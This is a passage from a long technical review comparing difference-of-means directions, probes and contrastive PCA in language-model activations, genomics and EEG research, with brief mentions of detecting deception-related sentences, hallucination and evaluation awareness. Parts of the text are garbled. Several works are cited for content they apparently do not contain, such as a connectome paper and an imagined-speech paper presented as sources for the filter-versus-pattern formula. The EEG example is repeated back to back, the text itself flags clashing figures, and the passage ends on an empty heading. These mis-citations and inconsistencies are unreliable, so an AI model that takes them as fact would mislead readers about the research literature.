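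Ordinary PCA software subtracts the mean first, which would delete μμᵀ. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes a common remedy, which is to multiply each difference by 1 or −1 at random so that the average is close to zero and the second moment is unchanged. The steering toolkit EasySteer (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) includes a version that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both activations. This leaves dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2, so the leading direction is again that of the second moment. PCA does not determine the direction's sign, so EasySteer sets it to give positive examples the higher average projection.

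In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) compared the difference of means with PCA on paired differences. The comparison covered 17 concepts, including sentiment, sarcasm and deception, in each of six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, for a total of 102 cases. Language models wrote the sentence pairs, in which one sentence expressed the concept and the other was meant not to. Both methods used the same layer, training pairs and held-out pairs.

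The difference of means had a higher AUROC in all six models at two layers, by an average of 0.007 at one and 0.005 at the other. The gap depended on how far the two directions diverged, as the identity predicts. It averaged 0.003 where their cosine was at least 0.99 and 0.139 where it was below 0.90. Together with the middle group, these averages imply an overall gap of about 0.028, which is inconsistent with the averages for the two layers, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact sizes.

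The gap did not shrink as the number of training pairs rose from 10 to 200. More pairs would reduce sampling error, but they would not remove the pair-to-pair covariance from the second moment.

### How much a probe adds

Henry also trained logistic-regression probes and linear discriminants in the same 102 cases. Their average AUROCs were 0.998 and 0.997, compared with 0.965 for the difference of means. Most of that gap came from the 22 cases where the difference of means scored below 0.95. The logistic probe added an average of 0.119 in those cases, but only 0.002 in the 54 cases where the difference of means already scored at least 0.99.

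The difference of means was weak mainly on deception, threat severity, causation and authorization. For the last three, the probe scored at or above its overall average, so the information was present and linear, but the difference of means captured it poorly. For deception, the difference of means scored 0.880 and the probe 0.976, the probe's weakest result. The data may partly explain these deception scores. Human raters judged the deception pairs valid in only about 63% of ratings, because many negative sentences expressed the opposite of deception instead of leaving the concept out. The task was to recognise sentences about deception, not to detect that a model is deceiving someone.

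A difference of means can also be a poor estimate of the true gap. With 16 independent positive and 16 negative prompts in the two-axis example, the topic component of δ has a standard error of 1.8, almost as large as its true value of 2. The behaviour component has a standard error of only 0.35.

Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, has this problem. Henry split the pairs in half and computed δ separately on each half. The two estimates had an average cosine of 0.76, compared with about 0.97 in seven other models. Probes still detected the concepts well in held-out sentences, with AUROCs of at least 0.89. Gemma-2 spreads the differences between paired sentences over many more directions than the other models do, so the average needs more pairs to become stable. It would need about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for an equally stable direction, based on a fitted curve. A split-half check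 like this takes almost no compute and can be done before any steering or ablation.

### When averages are enough

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compares truthful answers with hallucinated ones, which contain false or unsupported statements. It uses three datasets and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. The models read answers supplied by the datasets instead of writing their own.

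The projection onto δ had an average AUROC of 0.834, a discriminant with shrinkage reached 0.920, and logistic regression with a strong penalty reached 0.952. Accounting for spread, as the discriminant does, closed about 73% of the gap between δ and the best probe. Shrinkage blends W with a multiple of the identity matrix, much as Golkar and colleagues did for the variance ratio. Rescaling all directions to equal variance before training the logistic regression cut its AUROC to 0.790, probably because rescaling amplified noise along low-variance directions.

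A small neural network could also have used differences in spread between the classes, but it came within 0.002 of the linear probe in every case. The paper's title is therefore right in the sense that almost all the usable information was in the gap between the class averages, even though projecting onto δ was not the best way to use it.

Two other pieces of evidence in the paper are weaker than they appear. Removing the component along δ reduced detection to chance, but this follows almost automatically, because the two classes then have the same mean along every direction and a linear detector has no gap to use. The same operation would reduce every linear detector in the two-axis example to 0.5, even though δ alone scores 0.81 there and the discriminant scores 0.98. Lee and colleagues also found that the leading eigenvalues of the two classes' covariance matrices correlate above 0.96.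 Eigenvalues describe how much the data vary but not in which directions, so matrices as different as diag(25, 1) and diag(1, 25) have the same eigenvalues.

The contrastive methods did badly in this setting, as expected if the two classes have equal covariances. One test used the top 20 eigenvectors of the difference between the class covariances, which is contrastive PCA with separately centred classes and α = 1. A probe trained on those 20 projections scored 0.834, while one trained on 100 randomly chosen coordinates scored 0.840. On the TruthfulQA dataset, a method labelled gcPCA scored 0.699 with five components. Ordinary singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA, scored 0.795, and a version of the difference of means scored 0.893. The paper cites Abid and colleagues for gcPCA, so it may have tested the original contrastive PCA rather than the generalized version.

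With 200 or fewer labelled examples, partial least squares with three components, the first of which is parallel to δ, beat the full logistic probe. With 500 or more, the full probe was better.

None of these directions worked as a general hallucination detector. The δ vectors from different datasets had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.12. In a pilot with 817 examples, Lee and colleagues tested a direction learned from supplied answers on answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written itself. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing.

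### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues (2014) distinguished filters from patterns in neuroimaging, and the distinction helps explain why a good detector can be a poor steering vector. A filter is a set of weights used to extract a signal from the measurements. A pattern describes how the measurements change when the signal changes. Probes and discriminants are filters, but researchers often interpret their weights as if they were patterns.

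A brain-imaging paper, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, uses two measurements to illustrate the difference between a filter, the weights that recover a signal, and a pattern, which describes how each measurement changes with the signal. The first measurement is the signal minus some noise, and the second is the noise alone. Adding them recovers the signal perfectly, so the filter is (1, 1), which weights both equally even though the second contains no information about the signal. Only the first changes with the signal, so the pattern is (1, 0).

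The filter and the pattern can be much further apart. If the second measurement contains only a tenth of the noise, the perfect filter is (1, 10) while the pattern is still (1, 0), so their cosine is 0.10. Suppose these measurements are two coordinates of an activation, with refusal as the signal and prompt length as the noise. The filter detects refusal perfectly, but 99% of the squared length of a steering vector along the filter would lie on the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with refusal.

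*Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* gives the formula by which Haufe and colleagues convert a filter into a pattern. For a single signal it is

pattern = Cw / (wᵀCw)

where C is the covariance of all the measurements and w is the filter. In the two-axis example, C is [26, 1.5 / 1.5, 3.25] and the discriminant is (0.08, 3). Their product is (6.58, 9.87), which is 3.29 times (2, 3). The discriminant's pattern is therefore the difference of means. This holds whenever W is the covariance within the classes, so the two methods describe the same gap in different ways.

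Directions that maximize a ratio of variances are also filters. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* makes this point about common spatial patterns, a method for recordings of the brain's electrical activity that maximizes variance under one condition while minimizing it under another. Despite the method's name, researchers have to convert its weights before reading them as patterns, because the weights partly reflect noise that needs cancelling. The same applies to generalized contrastive PCA.

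The difference of means, δ, is the natural choice for steering because it imitates the change that accompanies the behaviour. Lee and colleagues compared it with a probe's weights in Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Moving the activations along δ changed accuracy by 5.8 percentage points between the two ends of the steering range, with accuracy above that of all ten random directions at one end and below all of them at the other. Along the probe's weights, accuracy stayed between 32.5% and 33.0%, within the range of the random directions. Yet the probe was a much better detector on this model and dataset, with an AUROC of 0.943 against 0.815. This was a single experiment, but Xu and colleagues also found that the probe's vector improved multiple-choice accuracy less than the difference of means in both models they tested, though the gap was only 0.1 points in one of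 them.

Directions learned through classification can still steer a model well. Beaglehole and colleagues trained nonlinear classifiers to tell concepts apart and used the directions that most affected the classifiers' predictions to switch Llama-3.1-8B from English to Spanish. They also show that two classes can be easy to separate along one direction while a different direction is needed to turn one class into the other. They consider it an open question why the two directions so often agree in language models.

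The discriminant is sometimes a better steering vector than the pattern. In the two-axis example, δ includes a topic gap of 2. If that gap comes from how the researcher collected the prompts, steering along δ will push the model towards irrelevant topics, so the discriminant is better. If the behaviour itself shifts the topic coordinate, the steering vector should include the gap, which the discriminant leaves out. The activations are identical in both cases, so each formula gives the same result in both. To find out which case applies, the researcher has to collect new prompts with the same mix of topics in both classes and check whether the gap remains.

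## What did genomics learn by subtracting background variation?

Geneticists have dealt with nuisance variation for much longer than language-model researchers have, and they can check some of their results against other kinds of measurement, such as protein levels or patients' responses to a drug. Genomics therefore offers better evidence about whether contrastive methods find anything real than tests on images of digits superimposed on grass.

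Much of the data describes gene expression, the amount of RNA a cell or tissue makes from each gene. Gorla, Sankararaman and colleagues (2023) note in *Phenotypic subtyping via contrastive learning* that the signals behind complex diseases are usually weak and involve only a small share of the measurements, while the largest variation most often comes from ancestry, the mix of cell types or technical differences.

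In Abid and colleagues' example using genomes of people from five Mexican states, PCA mostly reflected each person's proportions of European and Native American ancestry, which hid the differences between states. Geneticists can delete variants of European origin by hand, but only if they know which ones they are. Abid's team instead used contrastive PCA with a background dataset of people from Mexico and Europe, in which the same variation in ancestry dominates. People from the same state then appeared closer together. The two groups furthest apart in the plot, Sonorans and Mayans from Yucatán, also live furthest apart. The method used no geographic data, so this match is an independent but informal check on the result.

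### Negative-control genes and samples

An older remedy is RUV ("remove unwanted variation"), a family of methods that Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed introduced in 2012. The researcher first picks negative-control genes, which the condition under study should not affect. These may be housekeeping genes, which cells need for basic upkeep, or artificial RNA that the laboratory adds to every sample in equal amounts. If these genes are chosen correctly, any systematic variation in them is nuisance variation. Factor analysis, a relative of PCA, estimates how much of this variation each sample contains, and a regression then adjusts the other genes for it.

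Suppose a batch effect b and a disease effect d determine the expression of two genes:

gene 1 = 3b + d

gene 2 = 3b

Gene 2 is a negative control, and subtracting it from gene 1 leaves d.

Some versions of RUV use control samples instead, such as repeated measurements of the same tissue, whose differences cannot come from the disease. A background dataset works similarly. Healthy samples have d = 0, so they vary only along the direction (1, 1). Removing that direction from the patients' data leaves a number proportional to gene 1 minus gene 2, which again equals d.

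To use negative-control genes, researchers must know which genes the condition does not affect, while a background dataset requires samples without the condition. Subtracting gene 2 would remove part of the disease effect if the disease also raised gene 2, and subtracting the background would do the same if some of the healthy samples had undiagnosed disease. Researchers typically use RUV to find the genes that respond to a condition when they already know which samples have it, whereas they use contrastive methods to look for unlabelled differences among the patients.

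For language models, a background dataset is easier to find than a negative control. A researcher can collect prompts that the model does not refuse, but any coordinate of an activation might vary with refusal, so there is no obvious counterpart to a housekeeping gene.

### The shared-plus-specific model

Contrastive PCA subtracts one covariance matrix from another without saying how the data arose. Severson, Ghosh and Ng (2019) proposed a model that does, which Hawke and colleagues describe in their review:

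target sample = μ_X + Sz + Wt + noise

background sample = μ_Y + Sz + noise

Each sample has a short list z of hidden factors that occur in both datasets, such as batch or cell type. Target samples also have a list t of factors that occur only in the target. Each column of S (for z) or W (for t) gives the change in every measurement when the corresponding factor rises by one. To generate a target sample, the model draws z and t from standard normal distributions, then adds together Sz, Wt, the target mean μ_X and independent noise of variance σ². For a background sample, it leaves out Wt. The researcher wants W because its columns span the directions of variation found only in the target.

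The model implies the two covariance matrices

C_X = SSᵀ + WWᵀ + σ²I

C_Y = SSᵀ + σ²I

so C_X − C_Y = WWᵀ, and with enough samples contrastive PCA at α = 1 recovers the directions in W.

In the two-gene example, S is (3, 3) and W is (1, 0). With noise of variance 1, C_Y is [10, 9 / 9, 10] and C_X is [11, 9 / 9, 10]. Their difference is [1, 0 / 0, 0], whose top eigenvector is (1, 0). This is a pattern in Haufe's sense, because it shows that the disease changes only gene 1. Measuring the disease in a new patient requires a filter, and the model supplies that as well. Its best estimate of t is

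Wᵀ C_X⁻¹ (x − μ_X)

which here equals 0.34 times gene 1 minus 0.31 times gene 2, after centring. The negative weight on gene 2 cancels the batch effect. Contrastive PCA gives the pattern, (1, 0), at α = 1 but nearly the filter, (0.73, −0.69), at α = 2, so the best α for detection may not be the best for steering.

### A likelihood for contrastive PCA

Li, Jones and Engelhardt (2021), in *Probabilistic Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, use a different model, in which both datasets share a single matrix W. They choose W and the noise variance to maximize

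p(target | W, σ²) / p^γ

The best W makes the target data probable and the background data improbable. With n target and m background samples, the solution uses the top eigenvectors of C_X − αC_Y, where α = γm/n. When no values are missing, the method finds the same directions as contrastive PCA with the same α. It differs only in how it scales the axes and in having a solution only when α is below 1.

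Restricting α to a short range makes probabilistic contrastive PCA easier to tune but does not make its results more accurate. Li and colleagues compared the methods by silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. On the mouse proteins, contrastive PCA reached 0.425 at its best α and the probabilistic version reached 0.404. The probabilistic version improved steadily as α rose through its range. Contrastive PCA did best at low values of α, although the search went up to 241, where every background sample landed on the same point.

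Li's team can also measure uncertainty by drawing many plausible directions from a probability distribution instead of estimating just one. In a simulation with only two measurements, the draws pointed almost anywhere when each dataset had 30 samples, but clustered around the correct axis with 300. Their spread also depends on a learning rate that the researcher sets, so it is not an ordinary confidence interval. The simulation suggests that a direction estimated from a few dozen samples could be close to arbitrary.

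The likelihood in *Probabilistic contrastive dimension reduction for case-control study data* (2024) also allows for missing values, which contrastive PCA cannot handle. When Li's team deleted mouse measurements at random, the silhouette score held steady below 60% missing, but the only level they tested between zero and 60% was 20%. This matters less for language models because activations have no missing values.

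### Counts and sparse weights

Sequencing machines count RNA molecules, and chance alone makes large counts vary more than small ones. In a Poisson distribution, the simplest model of counts, the variance equals the mean. If a drug doubles a gene's average count from 50 to 100, the variance also rises from 50 to 100. Contrastive PCA on raw counts would show an excess variance of 50, even if the drug affected every cell equally.

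Jones and colleagues (2022) therefore built a Poisson version of the shared-plus-specific model. Hawke and colleagues explain that it includes a size factor for each cell, since some cells yield more molecules than others, and a multiplier for each gene that absorbs shifts in average expression. The hidden factors cannot be negative, so the target-specific ones can only add expression. The same false excess could appear in any activation coordinate whose spread grows with its average, even though activations are not counts.

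Contrastive components are also hard to interpret because they usually give some weight to every gene. Sparse contrastive PCA, which Boileau, Hejazi and Dudoit introduced in 2020, adds a penalty that sets most weights to zero, leaving a short list of genes whose functions researchers can look up. Sparsity is less useful for language-model activations because their individual coordinates usually have no known meaning.

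Boileau's team abbreviated sparse contrastive PCA to scPCA, but *Joint modeling of cellular heterogeneity and condition effects with scPCA* (Vöhringer, 2026) uses the same abbreviation for a different method, where "sc" seems to refer to single-cell data. Vöhringer's method fits a separate version of each component for every experimental condition, relative to a reference condition. It finds components that the conditions share and measures how they change, whereas sparse contrastive PCA looks for variation that only the target has. Vöhringer tested the method on 24,305 blood cells from eight lupus patients. About half of the cells had been treated with interferon beta, an immune signalling protein. PCA's second factor separated treated from untreated cells. With Vöhringer's method, cells of the same type lined up across the two conditions, and the change in the first component's weights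 showed which genes the treatment had affected in one family of immune cells.

### Neural versions

In the linear model, a factor shifts expression by the same amount in every cell. A drug that acts on only one cell type breaks this assumption. Abid and Zou's 2019 contrastive variational autoencoder replaces the matrices S and W with a neural network.

An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses a sample into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder that reconstructs the sample from the code. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, and training keeps that distribution close to a standard normal. The contrastive version has a shared code z and a specific code s. The decoder receives both codes for a target sample, but s is set to zero for every background sample. The decoder must therefore reconstruct background samples from z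 alone, which encourages z to carry the shared variation and leaves s for variation found only in the target. Training does not guarantee this split, so s can also encode some shared variation.

Weinberger, Lin and Lee adapted the design to single-cell RNA counts in 2023 under the name contrastiveVI. According to the scvi-tools documentation page *contrastiveVI*, the decoder outputs the parameters of a count distribution that allows for extra zeros, and it can take a cell's batch as an input. The method has no α to choose, but the result still depends on the background. If important target variation also occurs in the background, the model may not assign it to the specific code.

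### Leukaemia cells before and after a transplant

Abid and colleagues tested contrastive PCA on bone-marrow cells taken from a leukaemia patient before and after a stem-cell transplant. They used bone-marrow cells from one healthy person as the background and analysed the 500 genes with the highest variance relative to their mean. PCA mixed the two samples, while contrastive PCA separated them more clearly. They then added cells from a second patient, also taken before and after a transplant. At least three of the four samples separated better than under PCA, and the two patients' cells looked more alike after the transplant than before it. They presented this similarity as a hypothesis for others to test.

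Li and colleagues later measured the separation for one patient, using 4,501 patient cells and 1,985 healthy ones. The best silhouette scores were 0.20 for contrastive PCA and 0.23 for the probabilistic version, so the groups still overlapped considerably. The review *Enhancing scientific discoveries in molecular biology with deep generative models* reports that the contrastive autoencoder also helped distinguish a leukaemia patient's cells before and after treatment.

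These plots separate already known groups more clearly, but they do not show that treatment caused the separation. The samples came from different times and probably different laboratory runs, and if the stem cells came from a donor, the later cells also carried a different person's genes. Contrastive PCA could not discount differences between people, because a background from one healthy person contains only differences between that person's cells.

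### Cells with altered genes

Genetic screens provide a more natural background. Researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to alter different genes in different cells, leave some cells unaltered as controls, and measure gene expression in all of them. The controls share the nuisance variation, such as differences in stage of growth and division, but not the effects of the alterations.

Lopez, Huetter and colleagues (2024), in *Toward the Identifiability of Comparative Deep Generative Models*, tested contrastiveVI on 33,820 leukaemia cells from a screen of 105 genes and 131 pairs of those genes. They clustered the cells by specific code and measured how well the clusters matched biological labels for the alterations, using two scores. The adjusted Rand index is about 0 for random clusters and 1 for a perfect match, and normalized mutual information is also 1 for a perfect match. Their overlap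 score measures how well a linear regression predicts one code from the other, so lower is better.

| Method | Adjusted Rand index | Normalized mutual information | Silhouette | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variational autoencoder | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Contrastive variational autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| contrastiveVI | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Lopez and colleagues' version | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

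The ordinary autoencoder has only one code, which Lopez and colleagues split with contrastive PCA in their simulations and presumably here too. ContrastiveVI's shared and specific codes overlapped less than half as much, but its adjusted Rand index, which measures the match with the labels, was only 0.02 higher. That difference is well within the variation between training runs (standard deviation 0.05 to 0.06 for these two methods). Even the best version, which limits the dependence between the codes during training, gained only 0.06. On this dataset, separating shared from specific variation more cleanly did little to help recover the biology.

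CRISPR does not work in every cell. An unaltered target cell looks like a control but is labelled as altered. Weinberger, Conrad and Ashuach (2024), in *Modeling variable guide efficiency in pooled CRISPR screens with ContrastiveVI+*, added a binary variable to the model for whether the alteration worked in each target cell. The cell's specific code comes from a distribution centred on a mean for the targeted gene if the alteration worked, and on the control mean if it failed.

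They first tested the model on a 25-gene screen in which the original researchers had also measured PD-L1, a protein on the cell surface. Among the cells that the model classified as altered, PD-L1 was lower than in controls for five genes of an immune signalling pathway and higher for two others. Because the model used only RNA, the protein measurements are independent evidence that the selected cells had changed. But grouping the cells by their labels could have revealed some of the same shift, so the protein data do not show how much the model added.

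In a second screen, covering 336 genes, the new model's clusters matched known biological pathways substantially better than contrastiveVI's did. But the comparison favoured the new model, because it used the identity of each cell's target gene during training and because Weinberger and colleagues scored it only on cells it classified as altered, while scoring contrastiveVI on all cells.

Prompts can fail in a similar way. The researcher can tell from the output when a model answers a request meant to trigger a refusal, but may not be able to tell when a prompt fails to trigger evaluation awareness.

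### Asthma and shared variation

Gorla, Sankararaman and colleagues developed Phenotype Aware Components Analysis (PACA) to find disease subtypes without a contrast parameter. PACA first finds a weighted combination of patients and a weighted combination of controls whose profiles across all measurements correlate as strongly as possible. The resulting profile is a direction of shared variation. PACA finds more of these directions in the same way, removes them all from the patients' data and runs ordinary PCA on what remains.

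In the data that Gorla and colleagues analysed, a significance test suggested removing a few hundred directions, more than necessary. PACA therefore searches for the smallest number that reveals variation unique to the patients. It removes fewer directions than contrastive PCA with a very large α, which excludes every direction in which the controls vary, even by chance.

PACA assumes that the disease direction is at right angles to the shared ones. In the two-gene example, the disease direction (1, 0) is instead at 45 degrees to the batch direction (1, 1), so removing the batch direction also removes half the variance that the disease causes. PCA on the remainder returns (0.71, −0.71), which is close to the filter but far from the pattern. Gorla's team found that PACA is less sensitive when its assumption fails, but they accept this to avoid mistaking nuisance variation for disease.

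*Epigenetic patient stratification reveals a sub-endotype of type 2 asthma* (Gorla, Witonsky and colleagues, 2025) applied PACA to DNA methylation, chemical marks on DNA that influence gene activity, using blood samples from 618 Latino children with asthma and 398 without. The team kept the 7,662 of 751,876 methylation sites that had at least a weak association with asthma, and PACA combined these into one score per patient. They then applied the same score to 429 African American children with asthma. In both groups of patients, high scores were associated with worse lung function and higher levels of two markers of allergic inflammation: eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, and the antibody IgE. The team reports that existing contrastive methods did not produce a similarly meaningful score.

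The score also helped show when IgE predicts a child's response to albuterol, a common asthma inhaler. Among Latino children with above-median scores, higher IgE was associated with better odds of a response (odds ratio 1.42). Below the median, the odds ratio was 1.05, which is compatible with no relationship. In a direct test, the relationship between IgE and drug response changed with the score in both groups of children (P = 0.005 and P = 0.0000033).

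Blood is a mixture of cells, so a high score might only have meant more eosinophils. Gorla and colleagues therefore examined purified eosinophils from 24 people in Canada, most of them adults. Methylation at sites linked to the score was also associated with asthma in these cells (P = 0.014), so eosinophil count could not explain the whole signal. The sample was small, and the check covered only a few of the score's thousands of sites.

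The last check used a trial of omalizumab, a drug that blocks IgE, in 300 adults. The researchers tested a gene-expression signature they had derived from patients with high methylation scores, instead of the methylation score itself. Patients with a strong signature had 24% more asthma attacks on average than at the start of the trial (P = 0.004), and whether they received the drug or a placebo did not explain the increase. The drug outperformed the placebo in patients with a weak signature (P = 0.019) but not in those with a strong one (P = 0.48). Showing that the drug works better in one group than in the other would require a direct test of the difference, like the one for IgE and albuterol, rather than a comparison of these two P-values. The evidence is therefore stronger that the signature predicts worse asthma than that it predicts who will benefit from omalizumab.

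## What did neuroscience learn by comparing two recording conditions?

The leukaemia comparison used background cells from a different person, but neuroscientists can often record the same brain with the same sensors under two conditions. Koles, Lazar and Zhou published a method for comparing variances between two sets of recordings, now called common spatial patterns, in 1990, 27 years before Abid and colleagues' preprint on contrastive PCA.

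### Common spatial patterns

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The signals spread as they pass through the head, so each electrode picks up a mixture of sources. *Optimizing Spatial Filters for Robust EEG Single-Trial Analysis* (Blankertz, Tomioka and colleagues, 2008) cites a simulation in which only half of the signal at each electrode came from sources within 3 centimetres.

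A brain-computer interface uses brain signals to let a person control a device, for example by imagining movements. At rest, the brain's motor areas produce a rhythm of about 8 to 14 cycles per second. Imagining a movement of the left or right hand weakens this rhythm on the opposite side of the brain. After filtering to keep only the relevant frequencies, the signal swings around zero in both conditions, but the size of the swings, measured by the variance, differs. A difference of means would therefore find almost nothing.

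Common spatial patterns looks for a weighting w of the electrodes whose combined signal has high variance in one condition and low variance in the other. If C_L and C_R are the covariance matrices for imagined left-hand and right-hand movement, the weightings are the solutions of

C_Lw = λC_Rw

where λ is the ratio of the two variances. The solution with the largest λ responds most strongly to left-hand imagery relative to right-hand imagery, and the one with the smallest λ does the reverse. Blankertz and colleagues also wrote the objective as the difference between the two variances divided by their sum, which is the objective of generalized contrastive PCA, published 17 years later.

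Suppose l and r are uncorrelated rhythms from the left and right motor areas, and two electrodes record

left electrode = 2l + r

right electrode = l + 2r

Suppose the left electrode records 2l + r and the right electrode records l + 2r, where l and r are uncorrelated rhythms. During left-hand imagery, l has a variance of 4 and r a variance of 1, and during right-hand imagery these values are swapped. The variance at the left electrode is then 17 in the first condition and 8 in the second, a ratio of 2.1. The weighting (2, −1) gives 2(2l + r) − (l + 2r) = 3l, which cancels r and raises the ratio to 4. Common spatial patterns finds this weighting from the covariance matrices of the two conditions, C_L and C_R, so the researcher does not need to know how the rhythms mix. Contrastive PCA with α = 1 returns (1, 0), the left electrode alone, because C_L − C_R is [9, 0 / 0, −9]. It would return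 (2, −1) at α = 4, but 4 is the best variance ratio, which the researcher does not know in advance.

### How well it classifies imagined movements

*Real-Time EEG Analysis with Subject-Specific Spatial Patterns for a Brain–Computer Interface (BCI)* (Guger, Ramoser and Pfurtscheller, 2000) tested the method on three men who had taken part in similar experiments. Each wore 27 electrodes and imagined moving the hand indicated by an arrow on a screen. The system applied four weightings, two from each end of the range of λ, and measured the variance of each combined signal over one second. A linear discriminant classified the logarithms of these variances, and a bar on the screen showed the result.

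After three days of training, the error rates were 1.8%, 6.8% and 14%, compared with 50% for guessing. Each figure is from the moment in the trial when that man's error rate was lowest, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. In the first sessions with feedback, the lowest error rate had been 19% for one man and about 50% for the other two. The improvement could have come from practice or from the new weightings and classifiers that Guger and colleagues computed between sessions.

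Blankertz and colleagues report a larger study of 14 beginners, 12 of whom could control a cursor in their first session. The team could not train a usable classifier for one person. The other 13 hit the correct target 83% of the time on average, ranging from 54% to 93%. *Optimizing spatial filters for BCI* reports similar variation among five people. With 100 training trials, the error rates for common spatial patterns ranged from 2% to 45%. With 200 trials, the highest error rate fell to 34%.

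A researcher can classify two conditions accurately without knowing which one changed the signal. Blankertz and colleagues give the example of a weighting that focuses on the right hand's motor area. Its output has high variance when a person imagines moving a foot and low variance when the person imagines moving the right hand. The hand imagery may have weakened the rhythm, or the foot imagery may have strengthened it. The ratio of variances is the same either way, so the researcher needs a third condition, such as rest, to tell which happened.

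### Generalized eigendecomposition and a test for chance

The same calculation works for any pair of covariance matrices. Neuroscientists call it generalized eigendecomposition and have used it to compare activity before and after a stimulus, or one frequency band with the whole signal. In their comment on generalized contrastive PCA, Woller and colleagues recommended Cohen's (2021) overview, *A tutorial on generalized eigendecomposition for denoising, contrast enhancement, and dimension reduction*. Cohen points to earlier introductions by Parra and colleagues (2005), de Cheveigné and Parra (2014), and Haufe and colleagues (2014).

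The tutorial also explains how to attach a p-value to a component. If two conditions have the same true covariance, every variance ratio should be 1. In a finite sample the largest ratio will exceed 1 by chance, so the researcher needs to know how large a ratio chance can produce. In Cohen's example, each of 100 trials supplies one covariance matrix from before the stimulus and one from after it. The researcher randomly assigns these 200 matrices to the two conditions, repeats the decomposition and records the largest ratio. If 4 of 1,000 shuffles produce a larger ratio than the real data, the p-value is 0.004.

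A researcher could do the same with prompts by shuffling them between the target and background datasets. In the earlier example with 500 prompts per dataset, the shuffled datasets would also produce perfect scores, so the real result would not be significant.

However, a direction that encodes an irrelevant difference between the two datasets, such as prompt length, can also pass this test. Cohen therefore advises matching the datasets on as many features as possible, as in any experiment with a control condition.

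### Demixed PCA

Demixed PCA compares many conditions at once. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) applied it to recordings of 832 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. In each trial, a monkey felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and pressed one of two buttons to report which had the higher frequency. The six possible frequencies of the first vibration and the two possible decisions gave 12 conditions.

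Most neurons in this part of the brain respond to several variables at once. The following table shows average firing rates, in spikes per second, for an invented neuron at one moment in a simplified version of the task.

| | Left button | Right button | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequency | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| High frequency | 20 | 24 | 22 |
| Average | 15 | 19 | 17 |

Averaging over the decisions leaves a difference of 10 between the rows, which is the effect of the stimulus. Averaging over the stimuli leaves a difference of 4 between the columns, which is the effect of the decision. Averaging over both gives 17, and the change in this average during the trial is the effect of time. Here these effects add up exactly to the four firing rates. In real data, the effect of the decision may also depend on the stimulus, which is called an interaction.

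Demixed PCA splits the activity of every neuron in this way and then finds separate components for each part. Let X be the full activity and X_s the part that depends on the stimulus. A matrix D compresses the full activity into a few components, and a matrix F expands them again. The method chooses both to make FDX as close as possible to X_s. The squared error has two terms:

‖X_s − FDX‖² = ‖X_s − FDX_s‖² + ‖FD(X − X_s)‖²

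The first term is the stimulus variation that the components don't capture, and the second is the variation from time, decisions and noise that enters them. D contains filters and F contains the corresponding patterns, in Haufe's sense. An exact solution uses linear regression to predict X_s from X, then applies PCA to the predictions.

The second term acts as a background dataset because it penalizes variation that is irrelevant to the stimulus. But this variation comes from the same recording, and the researcher must label every trial with its stimulus and decision. The design is also crossed, so every stimulus occurs with every decision. Demixed PCA has no separate component for an unlabelled variable. Contrastive PCA needs neither trial labels nor a crossed design, and it can reveal unlabelled groups.

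In the monkey data, Kobak and colleagues measured how much of each component's variance came from its largest source: time, stimulus, decision or their interaction. A perfectly separated component scores 1, and an even mixture of the four scores 0.25. The first 15 demixed components averaged 0.98, compared with 0.76 for ordinary PCA and 0.55 for individual neurons. Demixed PCA also captured almost as much total variance as ordinary PCA. The team computed these scores on the same averages it used to find the components, which favours demixed PCA. But the stimulus and decision components classified held-out trials better than chance during parts of the task.

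In a 2014 preprint, *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues estimated that about 90% of the signal variance in this dataset depended only on time within the trial, not on the stimulus or the decision.

Demixed PCA is still in use. In *The geometry of cognition*, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) include it in their review of methods for analysing neural populations, but warn that separate components for stimulus and decision do not imply separate groups of neurons. Kobak and colleagues had looked for such groups in four datasets and found none, because each component drew on neurons across the whole population.

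### Looking for replay in the hippocampus

Some neurons in the hippocampus, called place cells, fire when an animal is in a particular location. According to the review *Reactivation, Replay, and Preplay*, cells that were active while an animal explored become active again during later sleep. Neuroscientists call this replay when the cells fire in the same order as they did during exploration. To find repeated activity, researchers usually record activity during a task as a template, then search later recordings for matches.

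de Oliveira and colleagues tested whether generalized contrastive PCA could find the repeated activity without a template. They used published recordings from rats that ran along a track for water and received an unpleasant puff of air at a fixed point when running in one direction. The target was activity recorded after the task, and the background was activity recorded before it. The method received no recordings from the track and no information about the rat's position.

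The team then projected the activity from the track onto the two leading components. The start of the track, the location of the air puff and the end appeared as distinct regions, connected by bundles of trajectories. Ordinary PCA on the track recordings gave a similar picture, but PCA on the recordings from before or after the task did not. An arbitrary projection of place-cell activity would therefore probably not have produced it. When contrastive PCA computed two components, only α = 1.43 revealed the track, out of the values that its automatic procedure returned.

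De Oliveira's team confirmed the result by comparing the plots by eye, without a numerical score or a shuffling test. The researchers who made the recordings had already found reactivation in them using templates, which independently supports the result. But neither the plots nor the method can establish that the cells fired in the original order. A covariance matrix stays the same if the time points are rearranged, so it shows only which neurons tended to be active together. The result is therefore better evidence of reactivation than of replay in the strict sense.

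### What crossed conditions add

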